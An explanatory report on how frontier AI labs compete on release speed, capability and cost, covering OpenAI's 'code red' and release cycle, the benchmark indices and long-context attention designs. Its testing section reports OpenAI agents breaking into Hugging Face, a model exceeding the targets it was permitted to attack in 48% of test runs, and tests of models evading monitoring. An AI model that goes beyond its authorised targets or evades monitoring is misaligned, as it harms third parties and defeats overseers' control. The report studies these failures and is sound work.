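# How frontier AI developers compete: speed of release, depth of capability and cost

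## Who competes at the frontier, and what speed, depth and cost mean

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and other data, then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nine companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company whose best model matches the most capable one available or is only months behind it. These companies compete on how soon they release new models (speed), how hard a problem the models can solve (depth) and how much the models cost to use. Leads have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped research institute Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

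### The competitors in December 2026

| Developer | Models | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Subscriptions to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex; access for other firms' software |
| Anthropic | Claude | Access for businesses and programmers, directly and through cloud providers; the coding tool Claude Code |
| Google | Gemini | AI inside Search and its other products; subscriptions; cloud access |
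| Meta | Muse | Advertising on its social networks, with Muse as a personal agent; low-cost access |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Grok | The Grok chatbot; access for developers |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | Low-cost access to models that anyone can download |
| Moonshot | Kimi | The Kimi assistant; access to downloadable models |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Cloud computing, with Qwen as one of the services |
| Z.ai | GLM | Access to downloadable models, many of them for coding |

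Below the top two, the order changes within weeks. In early September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Z.ai, with Google seventh. By 30 September Gemini 4 Argon had returned Google to the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles*.

The Chinese developers are close enough to count as frontier labs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months, though each score is uncertain by a few points. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity.

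### How developers make and sell a model

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a huge amount of data, and shorter stages then shape how the model reasons and behaves. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Developers pay the large cost of training before making any sales, whereas the cost of inference grows with every customer.

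Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's API price is the published charge per million input and output tokens for using it through the developer's interface. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* sets the price of Astra, its strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the November price survey by TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output.

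The context window is the number of tokens a model can consider at once. The leading American models now have context windows of about a million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* equates to about 1,500 A4 pages.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model uses for them. Customers pay for those tokens at the output price, usually four or five times the input price.

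An open-weight model has parameters that others can download and run, though its licence may restrict commercial use. Its users no longer depend on the developer, but they still need chips. To reduce the computing needed, many developers use a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose weights the company has not released, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them, or about 3%, at a time.

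### Why the three aims conflict

Developers use the same chips to serve customers, train the next model and run safety research, so an hour of chip time spent on one is unavailable for the others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The quarterly total is not broken down into customers, research and safety.

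Anthropic had the top-scoring model but lacked the capacity to promise it to subscribers for long. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that subscriptions would include the model for only the first two weeks, after which subscribers would need credits. It planned to restore subscription access "once capacity allows" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The labs' own staff now use the models to write code and run experiments, so research competes with customers for compute to run models as well as to train them. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

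Safety research draws on the same pool of computing power. To find out whether a model deceives its users or helps with an attack, researchers must run it many times, and to correct the fault they must train it again. None of this brings in money directly, and a release that waits for it earns nothing in the meantime. That makes safety work an obvious place to cut when demand jumps, though the cases below can only partly show how often labs have done so.

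The conflict is real at any given moment but weaker over a year. Customers' payments buy more chips, and better hardware gets more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab that serves customers well today may therefore have more to spend on depth and safety later, though it may choose to spend the money on other things.

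### Speed

Speed covers two intervals. The release interval is the time between one model release and the next, by one developer or across the industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. The interval would be much shorter if OpenAI's smaller models were counted too, since GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. Anyone making a claim about pace therefore has to specify which models they are counting.

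The other interval, from the end of a model's training to its release, matters more for safety because most testing of the finished model happens then. Developers seldom publish when training ended, but they do publish a knowledge cutoff, the latest date the training data covers, which gives a rough upper limit on the interval. GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff is 18 May, six months before its release, so the interval was presumably shorter than six months.

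By having several teams work in parallel, a lab can release models more often without testing any of them less. Shortening the wait between training and release is harder to do safely, because it means testing faster or testing less.

### Depth

Depth means both the hardest work a model can do and the effort it needs to do it. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on Artificial Analysis' main index, writes 10.3 million tokens over the whole set of tests and takes 3.1 minutes per task. At maximum effort, it scores 57, writes 54.3 million tokens and takes 19.2 minutes per task. Going from high to maximum effort adds only two of those 14 points but more than doubles the tokens.

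More effort can make the result worse. The testing firm Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a set of programming tasks at all five of its effort settings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest setting to 89.8% at the third, then fell to about 88% at the top two, where the model tended to write more complicated solutions with more errors.

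Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, cheaper models for simple ones and Fable 5.2 for the hardest, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Cost

Price per token is on the price list. Cost per task is what it takes to finish a piece of work, and it depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on their price:

cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

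Suppose model A costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and model B costs twice as much. Both process the same 100,000 tokens of documents, but model A generates 200,000 tokens in reaching its answer and model B generates 50,000. The job costs $0.20 + $2.00 = $2.20 with model A and $0.40 + $1.00 = $1.40 with model B, so model A costs 57% more even though its price per token is half of model B's.

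This happened with Claude Sonnet 5 in the summer of 2026. Its list price was $3 and $15 per million tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports test results in which an average task cost $2.29 with Sonnet and about $1.97 with Opus. On office work, Sonnet 5 went through about three times as many rounds of acting and checking as its predecessor. The article's charge of a hidden price rise is fair at list prices, but Anthropic was offering a temporary discount of a third, which lowers Sonnet's cost per task to $1.53, less than that of Opus. The Decoder itself gave the $1.53 figure some weeks later.

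Models with equal token prices can differ just as widely in cost per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both charged $10 and $50. At an equal score in September, the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable, mainly because Astra wrote less, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

Cost per task is the better measure, but it is also easier to skew in a developer's favor. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its own model one step below maximum effort and compared it with Fable at maximum, and that Fable's score covered 113 of the 122 tasks. Methods for calculating cost per task also change. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the total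 cost of its tests by the number of tasks, but it later weighted each test by its share of the index, so dollar figures from different months are hard to compare.

### Two indices of capability, and who led in November 2026

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, and any single one stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

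expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best explain thousands of such results.

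Epoch AI's capability scores use an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released nearly fourteen months later, at 150. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The general knowledge score includes a penalty for wrong guesses.

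Claude Fable 5.2 led both the ECI and the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put it at 174 on the ECI, with GPT-6 Astra at 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly drew level the following week. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61. Fable 5.2 leads that index only at its maximum setting; one setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

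A lead of a few points can also come from the choice of tests. In September Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to zero, though neither model had changed. The ECI's method changed on 4 November, and GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 166 in September, is now 169. Scores from before and after a revision are on different scales.

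The two indices sometimes rank models differently. In July, Claude Opus 5 ranked just above Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and just below it on the ECI.

A single number also hides the differences a buyer may care about most. In September GPT-6 Astra led the ECI overall and in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Highly specialised models can score low on the ECI while being excellent at their own work. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. The Intelligence Index consists mostly of English text, and separate tests cover speech and other languages.

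*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this objection by putting people on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ranking cannot place people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the essay uses four scales.

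A high score doesn't guarantee usable work either. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

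## OpenAI's code red and its rapid release cycle

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which went to the top of several widely followed rankings. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and over the next eleven months it released six more major models. By the end of that period its revenue had stopped growing, so the period is a useful but imperfect test of whether frequent releases increase revenue.

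### What the code red changed

Jacobs reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that OpenAI grades urgent problems yellow, orange or red, and that ChatGPT was already at orange. Altman wanted the chatbot to respond faster and more reliably, adapt better to each user and handle a wider range of questions. He encouraged staff to transfer to ChatGPT temporarily and set up a daily call for the people in charge of improving it. To make room, OpenAI put off work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, as Castanet reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*.

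ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Google could also pay for AI out of its existing revenue, while OpenAI depended on investors.

Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with GPT-5.2 but that the company had been building the model for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that test customers had already used it for several weeks, so a working version existed before Altman wrote the memo. OpenAI's executives had an obvious reason to deny a rush, but the ten days between the memo and the release were far too short to train and test such a model. The code red probably gave ChatGPT extra staff and chips, and helped to keep a planned release on schedule.

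GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back in the lead on the tests the company published. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, the model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The postponed work turned out to be valuable too. OpenAI launched advertising in 2026, and on Cyber Monday its ad sales briefly reached an annualised rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from a single day's sales and equals about 6% of the company's revenue. The code red probably delayed the advertising business by some months, and that business was growing quickly when OpenAI's main ones were not.

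### Eight models in a year

| Model | First release to customers | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 (since GPT-5) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

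The dates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from a timeline in Headless Mode's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, and the date of GPT-5.2 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex specialised in programming, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". It was OpenAI's best programming model for four weeks. On 5 March, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the general-purpose GPT-5.4 beat it on all the relevant benchmarks.

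OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). At the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and a post on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave 9 July as the general release date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, OpenAI aimed to handle professional work at a lower cost, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

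OpenAI released models fastest in the winter and spring after the code red. The seven intervals after GPT-5.1 average 53 days, but they lengthened during 2026, from an average of about 40 days for the four up to GPT-5.5 to 69 days for the three after it. Dating GPT-5.6 from its general release changes the gaps before and after it to 77 and 56 days, but doesn't change either average. Part of the final gap reflects OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Even before that decision, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said the company's release pace had fallen behind its rivals'.

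### How the count depends on the definition

Adding variants to the table makes OpenAI look much faster. It released a smaller, very fast version of its coding model on 12 February, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). It released GPT-5.3 Instant, a new everyday model for ChatGPT, two days before GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*. Including both splits the 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 into intervals of 7, 19 and 2 days. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex as a specialist model makes OpenAI look slower, because GPT-5.4 then comes 84 days after GPT-5.2.

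Counts for the whole industry have the same problem and a further one. The investment firm ARK, using Artificial Analysis data, put the median gap between releases at 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven labs and found average gaps of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall has nothing to do with any lab working faster, because the gap across an industry depends on how many labs are in it:

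industry gap = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ)

Here T is the average number of days between one lab's releases, and n is the number of labs. Seven labs that each release a model every 56 days together release one every 8 days on average. If three more labs join at the same pace, the average gap drops to 5.6 days, even though no lab is releasing models faster.

By Segreto's count, OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in early 2026, while Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. Anthropic had therefore nearly matched OpenAI's pace in 2025 and overtaken it by early 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) also found both labs accelerating, but it counted far fewer releases because it tried to exclude minor updates. In the year to June 2026 it counted six releases by Anthropic, five by OpenAI, four by Google, two by DeepSeek and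 none by Meta. OpenAI's five releases average one every 73 days, about twice the gap Segreto found for early 2026.

According to SwiftAlerts, Google sped up in the spring of 2026, but according to Segreto, it slowed down that year. The two counts end in June and July, before OpenAI's two longest gaps of the year and Meta's return to the top ranks. The description "Two labs are accelerating and the rest are not" was fair for early 2026 but no longer holds for OpenAI's main models.

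The strictest approach is to count only models that set a new record. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, an automatically generated report that nobody checked before publication, counts both these models and all releases. Together, ten labs released a model every 17.4 days in 2023 and every 4.3 days in 2025. Among models that took first place on one benchmark index, the average of the last five gaps fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Only 27 models set records, so one long gap can change these averages considerably, but they reflect the race better than a count that gives a small variant the same weight as GPT-6 Astra.

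### How long a lead lasts

Twenty-eight days is also a rough estimate of how long a lead now lasts. Google's lead with Gemini 3 lasted until December at the latest on the tests OpenAI published, and Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted about a week. First place has mostly passed between American labs because the best Chinese models are still some months behind on Epoch AI's scale.

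Often no single model led on every test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 scored 82.7% on a test of command-line work, against 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software problems, Claude led by 64.3% to 58.6%. GPT-6 Astra also led on only some tests in September.

If each lead lasts 28 days and a lab releases a model every 53 days, the lab would be ahead only about half the time even if every release took first place. OpenAI was ahead less often than that. To lead for most of the year, it would need to release record-setting models nearly twice as often, or improve each one enough that rivals took longer to catch up.

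### Why labs release often anyway

Because leads are short, a model that would take first place today may only match its rivals in a month. A lab that holds back a finished model for one more improvement may therefore lose the attention that the release would have brought.

Some customers also switch to a competitor's model. Google's latest model was gaining share in early December 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But switching takes work, because companies build software, instructions and staff habits around a particular model. Segreto is therefore probably overstating the risk in arguing that any lab that slows down will lose its API revenue within a quarter.

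When people use a model, the lab learns things that its own tests miss. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 partners before it released GPT-5.5. It used the limited preview of GPT-5.6 partly to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

The biggest change may be that labs no longer wait for a new base model, the product of pretraining, before releasing something. They improve the one they have with further, shorter training. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI built GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 on older base models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same knowledge cutoff, 31 August 2025, which is consistent with this. But an OpenAI research head said that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pretraining, so the company may have extended its old base model.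 As Segreto points out, a lab can switch from rare, large releases to frequent, small ones only once, so any further acceleration would have to come from something else.

SwiftAlerts suggests that AI itself might explain why Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their releases, because labs whose engineers use their own models to build the next ones should get faster with each generation. It acknowledges that more money, better management or a simple decision to release more often would produce the same acceleration. OpenAI's record since April 2026 does not fit the simple form of this idea well, because the gaps between its releases lengthened while its researchers' use of coding agents was rising fast. AI could still have sped up the research while larger models, more safety work and a government preview slowed down the releases.

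OpenAI also raised its prices with new releases. GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.2 cost 40% more, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input and $30 for output, and GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. The price of output tokens had risen fivefold in under ten months, though newer models often needed fewer tokens for the same job.

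### Less time for testing?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

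The evidence for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reported spending multiple weeks attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview and using over 700,000 GPU-hours, roughly a month of work for a thousand chips, on automated attempts to break them. This supports the company's reply, because a lab can run automated attacks in parallel and do months of searching in weeks. The 13-day preview then gave OpenAI more time, although the company wrote that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the norm.

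OpenAI initially withheld API access to GPT-5.5 because API use needed different safeguards, then opened the API the next day. Either the safeguards were nearly finished, in which case OpenAI gave up little by waiting, or the company was unwilling to wait more than a day.

More computing power helps only if the lab is looking for the right fault. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident to measure whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had run an automated search for ways users could get past the model's safeguards, but this failure was in the model's own conduct. More time or a better idea of what to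 test might have exposed it.

Fast releases have a safety benefit here, because OpenAI could replace the faulty model within about two months. But a replacement can bring new problems. In tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It released Astra anyway, with additional monitoring of the model's actions.

This evidence doesn't show whether the time for testing shrank further after April 2025. Knowledge cutoffs are little help when several models share a base. GPT-5.4 came out 186 days after its cutoff, but OpenAI could have spent most of those days on further training. Tests now use a large amount of computing power, and by September 2026 OpenAI was willing to shelve a model after testing it, but it is much less certain how much time people have to notice something unexpected.

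### Disruption and small steps

Rapid releases can also disrupt customers' work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, its head of post-training acknowledged that companies with instructions carefully tuned to an older model might see "small regressions", and OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 available for them. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra from the menu of its coding tool Codex on 2 December 2026, less than five months after their general release, and planned to move open conversations to other models from 23 December, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). Three GPT-5 models were also due to be removed from the API on 11 December, so a business that used both services had to check its work twice in a fortnight.

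Some of the improvements were small enough that a customer could reasonably have skipped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models fix software, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, GPT-5.4 57.7% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, a gain of three points in more than four months. GDPval scores rose by 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then by only two to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made larger gains elsewhere, including eight points on the hardest mathematics problems in its announcement, so the value of upgrading depended on the customer's work.

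### Did frequency pay?

OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. The Journal's sources blamed this largely on GPT-6.2's lackluster debut. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and did not recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, though the way it operated a computer impressed him.

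The dates do not fit that explanation well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so customers had it for only the last two weeks of a two-month stall. A poor launch can explain why revenue failed to pick up at the end of November, but not why it stalled in October, when OpenAI had no new top model to sell. The stall began during one of the longest gaps between releases in the table, which a defender of frequent releases could take as evidence for the strategy.

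By contrast, OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, and users received the model well. GPT-6 was a new generation, whereas GPT-6.2 mostly improved efficiency. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Two launches are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that revenue depends more on how much a model improves than on how soon it is released.

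Efficiency may even have reduced sales at first, because an API customer whose tasks cost a third as much has to run three times as many before OpenAI earns the same amount. OpenAI also accidentally undercharged most subscribers for GPT-6.2 at launch, which gave heavy users less reason to buy extra credits. After the correction, the affected subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol, which implies discounts of about 29% and 20%. Both the launch and the error came too late to explain October's sales.

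Competition is a more likely explanation for the slowdown over the whole period. Anthropic had gone ahead in tools for coding and office work, and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up. Growth also looks weak beside the 50% rise between the second and third quarters that Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Some customers may have bought in September what they would otherwise have bought in October.

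The flat revenue figure may also partly reflect how OpenAI calculates it. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a busy September would raise the starting point and a quiet few weeks at the end would lower the final figure. The figure comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing". Two flat months on this measure are a warning sign but weak evidence for any one cause.

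Frequent releases probably helped OpenAI stay near the top, and a lab that stopped releasing models for a year would have fallen well behind. But the releases did not give OpenAI a lasting advantage, because Anthropic was releasing models at least as often and Google could win customers while releasing fewer.

In December 2026 Brockman told staff to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it, and suggested that most projects should take around six months, according to *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Safety research seldom has a direct effect on revenue, and some of it takes longer than six months, so the instruction could displace it without anyone intending to. Three months earlier, Altman had defended a delay to OpenAI's stock market listing by saying that the company needed to be free to make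 decisions against its shareholders' interests.

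## Google's Gemini and the long context window

Almost two years before Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, Google took the lead on another measure, the amount of text a model can consider at once. On 15 February 2024 it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model with a standard context window of 128,000 tokens. Developers in a private preview could try an experimental window of a million tokens, which can hold more than 700,000 words, according to Google's *Gemini 1.5* (2024). Willison (2024) put that at around seven novels and noted that Google had promising research results with 10 million tokens.

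Google advertised the length of Gemini's context window as what set the model apart. The next day, *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), an article on Google's blog, described the window as the longest of any large foundation model to date.

### How long rivals took to follow

| Developer | Model with a million-token window | Date | Months after Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 |
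| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 (public test) | 12 August 2025 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | between March and June 2026 | 25 to 28 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 29 |

The follower lag is the time between one developer first showing a capability and a rival matching it. The shortest lag for the long context window was 14 months, whereas the leader in general capability now changes within weeks. The date for Kimi K3 comes from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). DeepSeek's date is a range because its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), appeared in June and compares the model with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. All four lags start at Google's private preview and would be a few months shorter if they started when Google opened the long window to everyone.

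Competitors took so long to copy Gemini's long context window partly because a developer has to train a model to handle long inputs. DeepSeek started V4's pretraining on sequences of 4,000 tokens, extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, and changed how the model handled attention along the way.

Google's long lead in context length gained it surprisingly little. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT still had more weekly users than Gemini had monthly users. Most people's questions probably fit into a few thousand tokens, so a million-token window mattered mainly to programmers and to firms with large collections of documents.

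### Why length is expensive

Models relate words to each other through attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, then blends their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The tenth token needs about ten comparisons and the millionth needs a million, so a text of n tokens needs

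1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2

comparisons. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times the work. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length. Attention is therefore a minor cost in a short chat and the main one in a very long prompt.

Memory is the other problem. To avoid recomputing the keys and values for each new token, the model stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values that the layer computes side by side), 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number:

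80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB per token, or 330 GB for a million tokens. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one customer's prompt would fill more than four of them, not counting the memory needed for the model itself. Ten customers with different documents would need ten such caches. Serving long prompts this way uses chips that could otherwise serve other customers or train models.

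### How newer designs shrink the cache

The calculation above already assumes that query heads are grouped to save memory. In a model with 64 query heads, eight heads can share each key and value. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large, about 2.6 TB.

A second method is to store less for each token. DeepSeek-V2 squeezed all of a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, called a latent, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains. DeepSeek V4 also merges neighbouring tokens, using two kinds of layer in alternation:

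- In Compressed Sparse Attention, the layer merges every four tokens into one entry. A small scoring component then picks the entries most relevant to the current token, 1,024 of them in the larger V4-Pro, and the layer attends only to those.
- In Heavily Compressed Attention, the layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries.

With a million tokens of context, a sparse layer stores 250,000 entries and a heavily compressed one stores about 7,800. Both layers also process the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most. The scoring component still has to check all 250,000 entries, so the work grows with context length, but each check takes little compute.

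DeepSeek says V4's cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size of the cache in a standard design with the same heads and number size as in the calculation above. That is under 7 GB, compared with 330 GB. V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation for each new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and that model was already efficient. DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a revised form of sparse attention in 38 of the model's 40 layers.

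Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3, which keeps no growing cache in 69 of its 93 layers, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a type of linear attention, in which total work grows in proportion to length instead of its square. Each of these layers has a table of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that, for each new token, the layer looks up the value the table gives for that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference. Old information fades at a different rate in each row of the table, so the model can keep some information and drop the rest.

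A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so Moonshot kept full attention in the other 24 layers, with a compressed cache like DeepSeek-V2's. SGLang, which makes software for running models, cites about 27 KB of cache per token on each chip for those layers. That comes to about 27 GB per chip for a million tokens, roughly a twelfth of the 330 GB in the example.

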